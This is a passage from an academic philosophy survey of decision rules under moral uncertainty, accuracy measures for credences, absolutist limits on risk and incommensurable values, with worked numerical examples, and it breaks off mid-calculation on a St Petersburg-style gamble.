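When moral theories are themselves risk-averse, the instruction to maximise an expectation has several meanings. *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2021) compares two options. Option 1 is sure to produce one outcome, but the agent has equal credence in a theory that values this outcome at 4 and one that values it at 0. Option 2 is a coin toss between an outcome that both theories value at 4 and an outcome that both value at 0. Both theories are risk-averse and value an even chance of 4 or 0 at only 1, which is what the risk-weighted formula gives with r(p) = p².

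Each option therefore gives the agent an even chance of ending up with a value of 4 or 0. Whether the options get the same score depends on when we apply the theories and when we take averages.

- *Standard* rule: each theory evaluates the option, including any uncertainty about facts, and we average the theories' verdicts. Option 1 scores ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. Option 2 scores 1, because both theories penalise the coin toss.
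- *Ex post* rule: each theory evaluates each outcome by itself, and we average over all combinations of outcome and theory. No theory ever evaluates a risk, so both options score 2.
- *Ex ante* rule: we first combine both kinds of uncertainty into the agent's overall chances of each level of value. Each theory then evaluates those chances. Both options score 1.
- *Reverse* rule: for each outcome, we work out the chances of each level of value given her moral uncertainty, let each theory evaluate them, and then average over the outcomes. Option 1 scores 1 and option 2 scores 2.

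The standard rule, which is the usual formula for expected choiceworthiness, penalises risks that come from uncertainty about facts but not those from uncertainty about morality, even though the agent is certain that caution about value is correct. This conflicts with the argument from analogy, which gives no reason to treat the two kinds of risk differently. Someone who accepts the analogy and is certain that caution is correct should apparently use the ex ante rule. MacAskill and Ord avoid the problem because they assume risk neutrality and use only examples in which the agent knows the facts.

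Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all such rules agree if and only if the agent is certain of neutrality about value, meaning that on the correct theory an option's value is the expected value of its outcomes. Few people, if any, are completely certain of this. Anyone else who is told to maximise expected value still has to choose between rules with different implications, and Dietrich and Jabarian don't try to say which rule is right.

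### Theories that leave people free

The formula also assumes that a single number can express how strongly reasons support an option. Kaczmarek and Lloyd object that this leaves almost no room for acts that are good but optional. Suppose you can stop a runaway trolley from killing five strangers by letting it crush your legs. You are fairly confident in a commonsense theory that permits the sacrifice but doesn't require it, and you have some credence in a demanding theory that requires it.

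If the commonsense theory gives both options the same score, then any credence in the demanding theory makes the sacrifice the only appropriate choice. If it gives them different scores, one option will still have higher expected choiceworthiness unless they happen to tie exactly. So however confident you are that the choice is up to you, maximising expected choiceworthiness almost always requires one particular option.

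Kaczmarek and Lloyd therefore distinguish how strongly a reason counts towards *requiring* an act from how strongly it counts towards *justifying* it. An act is permissible if the reasons for it have at least as much justifying strength as the reasons for any alternative have requiring strength. They illustrate this with a theory of Daniel Muñoz's, on which your right over your own body can justify keeping your legs without requiring you to keep them. If refusing to rescue the strangers has a requiring strength of ½ and a justifying strength of 10, and rescuing them has 5 for both, you may do either. Adding a sixth stranger to the track wouldn't change this, but if each option had only a single score and the two were tied, the slightest improvement to one would break the tie. If they are right, morality has to supply two functions, and an agent can act permissibly without maximising the requiring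 strength of her reasons.

### Desires in place of choiceworthiness

Nicholas Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes evaluating each option by how much the agent would desire it on the supposition that a given moral theory is true. These desires are then averaged, weighted by her credence in each theory. They replace the values that the theories assign to the options, and can reflect self-interest and other concerns as well as her commitment to morality.

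In his example, a lottery winner can donate her money to the charity Malaria Consortium or give it to her family. She has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory on which these options have values of 1,000 and 10, and 0.6 in a theory of special obligations on which they have values of 40 and 60. Donating has an expected choiceworthiness of 424, against 40 for giving the money to her family. But imagine that if she supposed the first theory true, her desire to donate would have a strength of 70 and her desire to help her family 40. If she supposed the second true, the strengths would be 20 and 60. Weighted by her credences, the expected strength is then 40 for donating and 52 for helping her family, so helping her family is the instrumentally rational choice.

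All the numbers now measure one person's desires, so they don't have to come from the theories' own scales. The method can therefore include the Ten Commandments, which forbid lying but give it no score. An improbable theory with enormous stakes dominates her choice only if she would care enormously about those stakes. Richard Bradley argues that comparing desires across different suppositions is confused, because a supposition is a standpoint from which we evaluate things. Makins replies that we readily compare conditional beliefs, and that someone can want to go to the beach more on the supposition that it is sunny than on the supposition that it is raining. This seems to show that at least some such comparisons make sense.

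Makins's solution helps less if the agent's only concern is to do what is right. She may want to know how strongly she *ought* to desire one option if one theory is true, compared with how strongly she ought to desire another option if a different theory is true. Her actual desires don't answer this, so the problem of comparing theories returns. Makins can set the question aside because his subject is instrumental rationality, and he accepts that someone who follows his rule may be open to moral criticism for her desires. His proposal still requires her to maximise an expectation, but morality no longer determines the value function. Two people with the same credences in the same theories could be rationally required to do different things because one cares less about morality.

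### Is there any such "ought"?

Hedden doubts that we need a rule for moral uncertainty at all. He accepts a subjective "ought" that depends on our beliefs about facts, because it relies on information we have, gives us advice we can use and helps explain why someone who justifiably mistakes rat poison for painkillers isn't to blame for giving it to a friend. He tentatively argues that none of these reasons supports a further "ought" that depends on our credences in moral theories.

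His argument about information is that fundamental moral truths may be *a priori*, or knowable by reflection alone. If so, nothing in principle prevents a person from discovering them. But MacAskill and Ord's example weakens this argument, because the thousandth digit of π can also be known a priori, and someone who has to bet on that digit before she can calculate it still needs a way to decide.

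As for advice, Hedden grants that an uncertain person often has reason to think further about morality. He objects to hedging because it seems to involve caring too much about avoiding wrongdoing as such, whereas good people care about particular things like their friends, honesty and justice. This objection may apply to someone who calculates her expected degree of wrongness without caring what makes an act wrong. It applies less well to Susan, who can split the drug because she cares about Anne and isn't sure how much Charlotte's welfare should matter to her.

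Hedden also notes that philosophers disagree about whether moral ignorance excuses people from blame. Even if it does, an excuse need not come with its own sense of "ought". An abusive childhood may partly excuse a violent act, but it doesn't follow that the person ought, in any sense, to have committed it. This is a good reply to anyone who infers the new "ought" from facts about blame alone, but MacAskill and Ord don't have to make that inference, because they intend their rule as a requirement of rationality.

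If Hedden is right, people can still be required to maximise the expectation of the correct value function, but nobody has to maximise a sum weighted by their credences in different moral theories. Suppose morality requires officials to maximise the expected number of people saved. An official still ought to choose response A in the disease case, even if she has a credence of only 0.1 in that theory and 0.9 in a cautious one.

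## Accuracy as the value function for belief

A person who is unsure which moral theory is true may have no single function to maximise, but beliefs seem to have their own standard. A patient might like to be confident that she will recover, but the accuracy of her confidence depends on how close it is to the truth, not on what she wants. *Epistemic utility theory* treats states of belief as options and measures how good each would be, purely as a representation of the world, in each way the world might be. *Veritists* hold that accuracy is the only fundamental source of this value, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains. If they are right, and if people ought to have the credences with the greatest expected accuracy, everyone must maximise the expectation of a function that doesn't depend on their desires or on any moral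 theory.

### Measuring inaccuracy

The accuracy of a credence can be measured by a penalty. Lower penalties mean greater accuracy, so maximising expected accuracy means minimising the expected penalty. For a credence of x in a proposition, the *Brier penalty* is (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and x² if it is false. The *logarithmic penalty* is −ln x if it is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false. A forecaster with a credence of 0.9 in rain gets a Brier penalty of 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it doesn't. The corresponding logarithmic penalties are about 0.11 and 2.30. The Brier penalty for a single proposition never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as a person approaches certainty in something false.

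If a person's probability for the proposition is p, the expected Brier penalty of holding credence x is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p − 2px + x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on x, and (x − p)² is zero only when x = p. Someone with a probability of 0.6 therefore expects a penalty of 0.24 if she keeps it and a greater penalty from any other credence. A measure of accuracy is *strictly proper* if anyone who holds a probability assignment, whatever it is, expects it to be more accurate than any other. The logarithmic penalty is also strictly proper, because the derivative of its expectation, −p/x + (1 − p)/(1 − x), is zero only at x = p.

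Other natural measures are not strictly proper. Suppose we penalise the plain distance from the truth, which is 1 − x if the proposition is true and x if it is false. Someone with a probability of 0.6 then expects a penalty of 0.6(1 − x) + 0.4x = 0.6 − 0.2x, which is lowest at x = 1, so she should become certain. Someone who especially feared large errors might instead square the Brier penalty. With that penalty, she should move from 0.6 to about 0.53, then from 0.53 to about 0.51, and so on towards 0.5.

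The plain distance is the square root of the Brier penalty, so all three measures rank the possible results of holding a credence in the same order. In practical choice, expected utility theory allows a cautious person's utility to be a curved function of value. If she applied most such curves to accuracy, her credences would be unstable, because she would expect different credences to score better than her own.

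### When every credence is available

If a person can adopt any credence, the one that matches her probability maximises expected accuracy on every strictly proper measure, so she doesn't need to know which measure is correct. The same is true when she plans how to respond to evidence. *Conditionalising* on evidence E means replacing her credence in each proposition with her old credence in it given E. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that if she knows she will learn for certain which one of several exclusive possibilities is true, planning to conditionalise maximises expected accuracy on every strictly proper measure.

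Another theorem shows that if someone's credences violate the laws of probability, then on any continuous and strictly proper measure, some credences that obey the laws are more accurate however the world turns out. Someone with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has a total Brier penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total of 0.5. This argument uses only dominance, so it doesn't depend on the claim that we should maximise an expectation.

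But for someone who already obeys the laws and has no new evidence, maximising expected accuracy only requires her to keep her current credences. If two people have seen the same clouds, and one has a credence of 0.1 in rain while the other has 0.6, each is required to keep her own. Each calculates the expectation with her own probabilities, so the calculation can't show whether those probabilities were reasonable.

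### A forced choice

The measures can disagree when some credences are unavailable. Suppose someone has a probability of 0.6 for a proposition but must adopt a credence of either 0.95 or 0.2.

| Credence | Brier penalty if true | Brier penalty if false | Expected Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty if true | Logarithmic penalty if false | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
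| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.3625 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 1.61 | 0.22 | 1.05 |

The Brier penalty favours 0.95 over 0.2 because 0.95 is closer to her probability of 0.6 (0.35 away rather than 0.40). The logarithmic penalty favours 0.2, because moving there from 0.6 adds about 0.38 to the expected penalty of about 0.67, while moving to 0.95 adds about 0.56. The two measures rank the four possible results in the same order but with different gaps between them, as the number of lives saved and its square root did in the disease case. The logarithmic penalty is much larger for near-certainty in a falsehood than for the other results.

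But if both available credences are on the same side of her probability, every strictly proper measure gives the nearer one higher expected accuracy. If she had to choose between 0.7 and 0.95, for example, she should choose 0.7.

People often choose between sources of evidence, though they don't normally have to choose between credences. Wayne Myrvold and Alejandro Pérez Carballo propose comparing inquiries by the expected accuracy of the credences they would lead to. Suppose a doctor thinks it equally likely that a patient does or doesn't have an infection. Test 1 has a 40 per cent chance of settling the question and otherwise gives her no information. Test 2 is certain to leave her with a credence of either 5/6 or 1/6. Test 2 is better by the Brier measure, because her expected penalty is 5/36, or about 0.139, compared with 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 after test 1. Test 1 is better by the logarithmic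 measure, because her expected penalty is about 0.42, compared with 0.45 after test 2. Even if she would believe exactly what her evidence supports after either test, she needs to know which measure is correct to choose between them.

### Arguments for one measure

Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew argued for quadratic measures of inaccuracy in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism I* (2010). These measures are the Brier penalty and versions of it that give some propositions more weight than others. They begin with the norm that people ought to minimise the inaccuracy of their beliefs. They then describe dilemmas that someone could face in trying to follow this norm, and show that only quadratic measures avoid them.

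Their proof assumes that inaccuracy depends on the Euclidean distance between a person's credences and the ideal ones, which are 1 for every truth and 0 for every falsehood. To find this distance, we square the error in each credence, add up the squares and take the square root. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* objects that they give no reason for using this distance. If we add up the sizes of the errors instead, their other conditions lead to a penalty equal to that sum. When exactly one of three propositions must be true, credences of 1/3 in each then have a total penalty of 4/3, while credences of 0 in each have a total penalty of 1. By this measure, the second set is more accurate whichever proposition is true, although it amounts to being sure that all three are false. That is a good reason to reject this measure,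 but it doesn't show that the Euclidean distance is correct, because many other measures avoid the problem.

Pettigrew developed a different argument in 2016, and improved it with Robbie Williams in 2023. It starts from Frank Ramsey's remark that if someone is always going to be equally confident that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, his best credence is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. If two of three propositions are true and a person must have the same credence x in all three, Ramsey's idea implies that 2/3 is the most accurate credence. The total Brier penalty, 2(1 − x)² + x², is lowest at 2/3, and so is the total logarithmic penalty. The total plain distance, 2 − x, is lowest at 1, which conflicts with Ramsey's idea.

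However, this test doesn't decide between the Brier and logarithmic penalties. Williams and Pettigrew prove that the test, together with continuity and *additivity* (adding up separate penalties for each proposition), picks out all the additive, continuous and strictly proper measures. The encyclopedia's main entry attributes the same broad result to Pettigrew's 2016 argument, although he and Leitgeb had defended quadratic measures.

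One way to narrow the family is to require symmetry. Under the Brier penalty, someone at 0.6 expects a move to 0.95 to add exactly as much inaccuracy as someone at 0.95 expects from a move to 0.6. Under the logarithmic penalty, the expected increases are about 0.56 and 0.33. Symmetry leaves only the quadratic measures, but it isn't obvious why we should want it. Being nearly certain when one's evidence supports 0.6 may well be a worse mistake than hesitating when it supports 0.95.

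James Joyce is more permissive. In 2009 he argued only that a measure must be strictly proper. He thinks that for any probability assignment, some evidence would make it the only rational one to have, such as the discovery that it gives the objective chances. If a measure let a person with that assignment expect another to do just as well, she could rationally switch, and the first would not be the only rational one. Alan Hájek replies that some assignments could not be chances, such as those that include credences about chances. Even if Joyce's argument succeeds, the doctor may use either measure to choose her test, so there is no single function whose expectation she must maximise.

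How we weigh different propositions also matters. Most people care more about the constants of physics than about the number of blades of grass on a lawn. When all credences are available, fixed weights don't change which ones minimise the expected penalty, since the total is lowest when each separate penalty is lowest. But Benjamin Levinstein points out that a proposition's importance can depend on how things turn out. Facts about someone's wellbeing become important to you if you meet and fall in love, but not if you never meet. Suppose errors about a proposition matter four times as much if it is true as they do if it is false. Someone who gives it a probability of 0.6 then minimises her expected weighted Brier penalty at a credence of about 0.86, so the weighted measure is no longer strictly proper. A veritist can insist that accuracy has nothing to do with importance, but then she has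 to explain why a good inquirer shouldn't spend her time counting blades of grass.

### Ghosts and the Brier penalty

In *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, Levinstein argues that we should reject the Brier penalty because of what it implies about uncertain evidence. Suppose you are almost sure that the car behind a door is blue, though it might be red. You also have a credence of about 0.0005 that ghosts exist, and you regard the two questions as independent. The door opens in fairly good light, and your credence that the car is red jumps to 0.99. What should you now believe about ghosts?

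The standard answer is Richard Jeffrey's rule, which multiplies your credence in each possibility where the car is red by the same factor. Your credence in ghosts then stays at 0.0005. Suppose you instead pick the new credences with the lowest expected Brier penalty according to your old ones. These are the credences closest to the old ones in Euclidean distance. Your credence in red has to rise by about 0.94, and you must divide this increase between "red and ghosts" and "red and no ghosts". When two numbers have a fixed total, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are equal, so each possibility gains about 0.47. Seeing a red car has therefore raised your credence in ghosts to about 0.47. If you had become certain that the car was red and conditionalised, your credence in ghosts would have stayed at 0.0005.

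Leitgeb and Pettigrew derived this updating rule themselves. In the abstract of *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* (2010), they say that Jeffrey's rule violates their accuracy norm unless we assume *rigidity*. Rigidity requires, for example, that your credence in ghosts given that the car is red stay the same when you become more confident that the car is red. Levinstein considers adding rigidity as a separate rule but finds this ad hoc. If accuracy is what matters, a person shouldn't give up expected accuracy to preserve a pattern among her old credences.

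Levinstein describes a forced choice that involves no learning, to answer the objection that old credences are out of date and should have no authority over new ones. An evil scientist makes Alice, who has the original credences, take one of two pills. One would give her the credences that include 47 per cent for ghosts, and the other would give her those that follow from Jeffrey's rule. If Alice measures accuracy by the Brier penalty, she should take the first pill.

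Levinstein shows that a logarithmic measure leads to Jeffrey's rule. The penalty is minus the logarithm of a person's credence in the complete possibility that is actually the case, and their other credences don't affect it. Pettigrew later proved that no additive, strictly proper measure yields Jeffrey's rule in this way, but the proof doesn't apply to Levinstein's measure, which does not add up strictly proper penalties for separate propositions. Using Levinstein's measure also requires assuming that credences obey the laws of probability, since a person who was certain of every possibility at once would get no penalty. It therefore can't be used to argue that people should obey those laws. Giving up additivity may not matter much in itself, because *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity* (Pettigrew 2022) strengthens the main accuracy arguments so that they no longer depend on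 it.

### Where to begin

All these calculations take the person's probabilities as given. Before she has any evidence, she needs initial credences, or *priors*, and she can't choose them by their expected accuracy without already having some. In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew proposes that the choice depends on her attitude to epistemic risk, and that rationality permits many attitudes.

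On his rule, a person ranks the possible results of each prior from most to least accurate and gives each position in the ranking a fixed weight. Suppose the only possibilities are X and not-X, and the better result has a weight of λ. If her credence in X is x, with x at least 1/2, the better result is that X is true. Her weighted Brier penalty is then λ(1 − x)² + (1 − λ)x². This has the same form as the expected penalty, with λ in place of p, so it is lowest at x = λ if λ is at least 1/2. If λ is 0.7, she may therefore begin with a credence of 0.7 in X or, by the same reasoning, 0.3. If λ is 1/2 or less, she must begin with 0.5, which has a penalty of 0.25 whether or not X is true.

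Once an agent has a prior, she learns by conditionalising. So two people with the same evidence and the same measure of accuracy can rationally disagree because they began with different attitudes to risk. In a review of the book, Babic (2025) notes that every prior is permissible under some attitude to risk.

Schwarz, in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, regards this as a serious flaw. Suppose you are stranded on an island and the first 17 birds you see are green. You should be fairly confident that the next will be green. But a risk-averse person on Pettigrew's rule must start with equal credence in every possible sequence of colours, so seeing 17 green birds doesn't change her credence about the colour of the next. Risk-seeking people can start with sensible priors, but they can equally start with priors on which 17 green birds make it likely that the next is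 blue. Pettigrew accepts that some permitted priors are bad for learning and stresses that nobody is required to have them. This reply helps the risk-seeking, who have other options, but not the risk-averse, who are required to have the equal prior.

Pettigrew also considers making priors agree with objective chances, but Schwarz replies that we often learn from experience without knowing of any well-defined chances. If Schwarz is right, we need standards of good evidence that don't come from the pursuit of accuracy.

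Attitudes to risk could also affect learning. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow replaced the expectation with Buchak's risk-weighted formula and adapted strict propriety to fit. They found that a person should then sometimes plan to respond to evidence without conditionalising, and should sometimes decline even free evidence. Greaves and Wallace's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes we should maximise expected accuracy.

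### Buying truths with a falsehood

Epistemic utility theory is often a form of epistemic consequentialism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* sums up this view in the slogan "the epistemic good is prior to the epistemic right". A well-known objection is that it permits a person to accept one false belief for the sake of many true ones.

Suppose Ann can clearly see a table in front of her. A mind reader has ten coins in closed boxes. If Ann's credence that there is a table is 0.01 or less, he will turn all the coins heads up, and otherwise he will toss each one fairly. Ann knows all this. If she is certain that there is a table, she should have a credence of 1/2 in heads for each coin, and her total Brier penalty is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she lowers her credence in the table to 0.01, she can be certain that all ten coins are heads, and her total is only 0.98.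 Her logarithmic penalty also falls, from about 6.9 to 4.6. Yet it seems absurd that she should disbelieve in the table. Selim Berker, one of the main critics of epistemic consequentialism, uses the phrase "the separateness of propositions" in a title, echoing the complaint that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons.

Such a trade is possible only because Ann's belief affects the coins. If her credences made no difference to what was true or to what she could learn, no error about the table could improve her accuracy about anything else, and she would get the lowest total by matching each credence to her probability. Strict propriety doesn't rule out the trade, because it compares credences while holding the probabilities of the facts fixed.

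Joyce and Pettigrew each accept that accuracy can favour strange credences when beliefs influence the facts. In a case they discuss, a mind reader will make X true if you have a credence of 0.8 in X and 0.1 in not-X, and will otherwise make sure that you are quite inaccurate. Joyce and Pettigrew agree that these credences are the only rational ones to have there, even though they violate the laws of probability. The same reasoning seems to support Ann's denial of the table. This result may be tolerable because mind readers are rare, but it leaves veritists unable to explain why Ann's denial seems so clearly unreasonable.

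Jason Konek and Levinstein respond that beliefs and actions have different *directions of fit*. We act to make the world match our aims, whereas a belief is supposed to match the world. They conclude that different principles govern the two, and that it is a mistake to judge a credence by the facts it would bring about. Kurt Sylvan holds that accuracy is the fundamental epistemic value, but that we should respect it rather than promote it. On this view, Ann would fail to respect the truth about the table however many truths she gained about the coins. Both replies fit our judgement about Ann better than Joyce and Pettigrew's does. But on both, a belief is no longer an option to be chosen for its results, which weakens the analogy with the official who must maximise expected lives saved.

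### Requiring and evaluating

Babic doubts that people can choose what to believe. If they can't, no rule can guide them in adopting credences, and measures of accuracy can only evaluate the credences they have. For example, a credence of 0.9 in heads for a coin of unknown bias is riskier than 0.5, because its Brier penalty is either 0.01 or 0.81, while the penalty for 0.5 is 0.25 either way. This comparison doesn't imply that anyone ought to move to 0.5.

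Babic reads Joyce's argument for obeying the laws of probability in the same way. Aaron Bronfman had objected that different measures of accuracy may favour different replacements for a person's faulty credences, so she may not know which to adopt. On Babic's reading, this doesn't undermine the argument, because the argument identifies a defect in her credences without prescribing a replacement.

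People can, however, choose what to investigate. The doctor has to decide between her two tests, and expected accuracy gives her a reason to prefer one. But tests also have drawbacks, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we can weigh an inquiry's epistemic value against its practical and moral value. If the more informative test is painful and the result wouldn't change the treatment, the doctor has good reason not to do it.

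## Prohibitions, incommensurable values and unbounded value

Zhao set up the disease case so that neither response breaks a moral prohibition. Many people believe that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they would have the best results. *Moral absolutists* hold that no amount of good can justify breaking certain duties. This view is easy to apply when we know what our acts will do. But driving to work carries a small risk of killing someone, and few absolutists think that makes it wrong to drive. They therefore have to say which risks of breaking a duty are acceptable.

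### How much risk of a killing?

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in 2006 that absolutists face a dilemma. An absolutist could give every killing infinite negative value and then maximise expected value. But an infinite value multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite. If one option carries no risk of killing anyone, she must choose it whatever else is at stake. If every option carries some risk, they all have an expected value of minus infinity, so an act that is certain to kill ranks no lower than driving to work, as Barrington notes in *Deontological decision theory* (2022).

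She could avoid the ties by comparing the risks of killing first and considering other benefits only when those risks are equal. But then she must always choose the act with the smallest risk of killing. Shelly Kagan, whom Barrington quotes, imagined that people who follow such a rule would have to "stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move".

The alternative is to set a limit. Suppose an agent may never do anything with more than a 10 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, but may take smaller risks if the benefits are great enough. She may then perform either of two independent acts that each carry a 6 per cent risk and have great enough benefits. The chance that at least one of them kills someone is 1 − 0.94² = 0.1164, or about 11.6 per cent, so the two acts together exceed the limit. The agent may therefore not press a single button that would do both, though she may apparently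 press two separate buttons one after the other.

An absolutist can reply that permissions often fail to combine. Someone who has $20 and owes a friend $10 may spend $10 on a book or $10 on a meal, but not on both. But buying the book leaves her too little money to buy the meal and repay her friend, whereas a risky act that turns out to be harmless leaves the next one as safe as before. If past risks don't count, someone may take 50 such risks one at a time, with about a 95 per cent chance of killing someone along the way. If they do count, a careful driver eventually uses up her allowance of risk and has to stop driving, while a beginner may continue.

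Another way to set a limit is to ignore any state of the world whose probability falls below a threshold. Barrington objects with a case about two military commanders who each want to test a missile. Boris's missile has a probability of 0.004 of hitting a building with 100 civilians inside. Doris's has the same probability of going astray, but in that case it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 civilians or one with 101. If the threshold is 0.003, Boris must take the accident into account, but Doris may ignore both of hers, since each has a probability of 0.002. The rule therefore permits her test but not his, although each would kill 0.4 people on average. By dividing the possibilities finely enough, one could ignore a risk of any size.

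Barrington's own theory, *Filtered Maximization*, uses two value functions. One, duty value, measures only how far an outcome respects or violates the agent's duties. The other, overall value, counts both violations and ordinary benefits. The agent first rules out every act whose expected duty value is below a threshold, whatever good it would do. She then compares the remaining acts by their expected overall value. Suppose each killing has a duty value of −10 million and the threshold is −1,000. An act may then carry at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person, or a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing two.

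For example, if driving to work in a safe car has a 1 in a million chance of killing someone, its expected duty value is −10, so it passes the filter. The driver should prefer it to staying at home if getting to work is worth more than 10. A self-driving car with a 1 in 10 billion chance is better, but someone who ignored small probabilities would see no difference between the two cars. Boris and Doris get the same answer as each other, because both tests have an expected duty value of −4 million.

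But the filter doesn't solve the problem of risks that add up. One trip in the safe car has an expected duty value of −10, and a plan to make 101 trips has −1,010, which is below the limit. So the driver may make any one of the trips but may not plan to make them all. Giving killing a large but finite negative value would avoid this, because the risks and benefits of any number of trips could be added together. But enough good could then justify a killing, which absolutists deny.

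Absolutists therefore have reason to accept some awkwardness about how to count acts. If they do, they must reject the requirement to maximise the expectation of one value function. If benefits can grow without limit, no finite value for a killing lets some benefit outweigh a small risk of it but no benefit outweigh a larger risk. Barrington also says that any act that passes the filter is permissible, and that choosing the best of them is *supererogatory*, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. On that view, maximising expected value isn't obligatory even within the limits that duty sets.

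Some researchers who design artificial agents also use more than one function. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and designers can try to make it moral by rewarding it for acting morally. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, compare three such designs. One uses a single "true ethical utility function", which at least gives a standard for calling the agent's behaviour moral. But a single number allows an act to be good in only one way, whereas moral reasons seem to come in different kinds. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues in which a vector of reward functions represents several ethical values. They have reservations about its fixed order of priority among values, since keeping a promise may matter more than someone's welfare in one situation and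 less in another. They also have reservations about how the design counts the agent's own objective as an ethical value and sometimes ranks it above others.

### When morality permits several functions

A fixed order is one way to combine different values, but perhaps some values have no correct rate of exchange at all. The careers in the army and the church seemed to be like this, since a slightly higher salary for one didn't settle the choice. Such options are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

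One can represent incommensurability with a set of value functions, each weighing the goods in a permissible way. An option is then clearly required only if every function in the set favours it. If morality permitted the official to measure value by either the number of people saved or the square root of that number, both responses in the disease case would be permissible, because the first function favours A and the second favours B.

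What follows is less clear when all the functions agree about the expectations but disagree about every possible outcome. This is the problem of opaque sweetening, which Hare raised in *Take the sugar* (2010) with a case about two closed boxes. In a version with numbers, one permissible function values A at 10 and B at 0, while another values A at 0 and B at 10. A fair coin toss has determined which box holds A and which holds B. The left box comes with a bonus that both functions value at 1. The table shows the value of each choice.

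| Function and choice | Left box holds A | Left box holds B | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function, left | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| First function, right | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Second function, left | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Second function, right | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Both functions give the left box an expectation of 6 and the right box 5. Hare leans towards *prospectism*, his name for the theory that an option is permissible only if it has the greatest expected utility on at least one coherent way of completing the person's preferences. It implies that you must take the left box. He argues that the bonus is a reason to take the left box and that you know of no reason to take the right one. He also compares this case with one in which a coin flip determines whether A or B is in a single box, and you may take the box with or without a bonus. You should obviously take the bonus. Your chances of getting A and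 of getting B are the same with two boxes, so if only the chances matter, you should take the bonus there too.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield argue in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that you may take either box. According to their principle of *Competitiveness*, an act is permissible if, however things turn out, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. You are choosing either between A with the bonus and B or between B with the bonus and A, and in both cases neither is better, so you know in advance that the right box will not give you a worse outcome. But with a single box, refusing the bonus always makes the outcome worse.

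They reject Hare's argument about reasons because we can't always consider the parts of an outcome separately. In their counterexample, a charity lets you take one of two boxes after a fire. One box holds a voucher for a suit shop and the other holds a voucher for a casual clothes shop, with a coin toss deciding which is which. The right box also contains a dollar. If the coin landed heads, the right box holds the suit shop voucher, and the charity has added a suit to each box. Considered item by item, the boxes give you the same chances of each voucher and of a suit, and the right box adds a dollar. But you very much want a suit together with the casual voucher, and only the left box might give you both, so you should take the left box.

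The voucher example shows that we can't always count items separately, but it doesn't show that we can't do so with the two boxes in Hare's case. We can't count the vouchers separately because a voucher's value depends on also having a suit. In Hare's case, each value function adds 1 for the bonus whether it comes with A or with B.

Francis and Gustafsson defend taking the bonus along these lines. They imagine a choice between two gambles, each of which makes you a lawyer or a poet depending on a coin toss. One gamble also adds $1 to your salary. The gambles are equally good for your sense of fulfilment, and the one with the extra $1 pays better on average, so the considerations you care about favour it overall. Someone who looks only at whether each final outcome is better overall misses this.

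They illustrate the mistake with a job offer. You can have $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, or a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss gives you $150,000 and 30 days on average, so if you value money and holidays linearly, you should prefer the sure package. Yet you might not prefer the sure package to either package the toss could give you.

Hare also considers the idea that you may defer to what you would prefer if you were fully informed. If you could see inside both boxes, you would have no preference for the left one, so perhaps it is permissible to lack that preference now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the same reasoning gives the wrong answer in other cases. Suppose one ticket gives you a bonus if a coin lands heads and another gives you the same bonus if it lands tails. You should be indifferent between the tickets before you see how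 the coin has landed, even though you wouldn't be indifferent afterwards. We therefore can't assume that every fact about our fully informed preferences carries over to our preferences now.

The permissive view faces a further difficulty if you play the game twice. Half the time, the two left boxes will hold one A and one B between them. Always choosing left then gives you A, B and two bonuses, while always choosing right gives you only A and B. Since always choosing right can lead to a worse outcome, Competitiveness no longer implies that it is permissible. Bales and colleagues also find it plausible that if some options can't turn out worse than an alternative and others can, you must choose one of those that can't. By that standard, always choosing right is impermissible even though each choice would be permissible by itself, which is similar to the absolutist's problem.

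These replies make a good case for taking the left box, but *Hard Choices Made Harder* proves that no decision theory for people with such attitudes can satisfy all of a handful of plausible constraints. The two functions also agree only when the left box's probability q of holding A is close to ½. The first favours the left box only when q is above 0.45, and the second only when q is below 0.55. Outside that range the functions disagree, and either box is permissible. If morality permits functions on which the difference between A and B is as large as we like, the permitted functions all favour the left box only when q is exactly ½.

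If the person must take the left box, it is because every permissible value function ranks it highest. She still does not have to adopt any one of these functions as the correct measure of value.

### The donor's gamble

A single value function can also fail to give a usable answer if there is no limit to how much value an outcome can have. Zhao describes a donor who can do a fixed amount of good for certain or take a gamble like the *St Petersburg game*. Suppose that we count the good in lives and that the safe option saves 10. In the gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first toss is heads, the gamble saves one life. If the first heads comes on the second toss, it saves two, on the third toss four, and so on, doubling each time. The expected number of lives saved is

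½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …,

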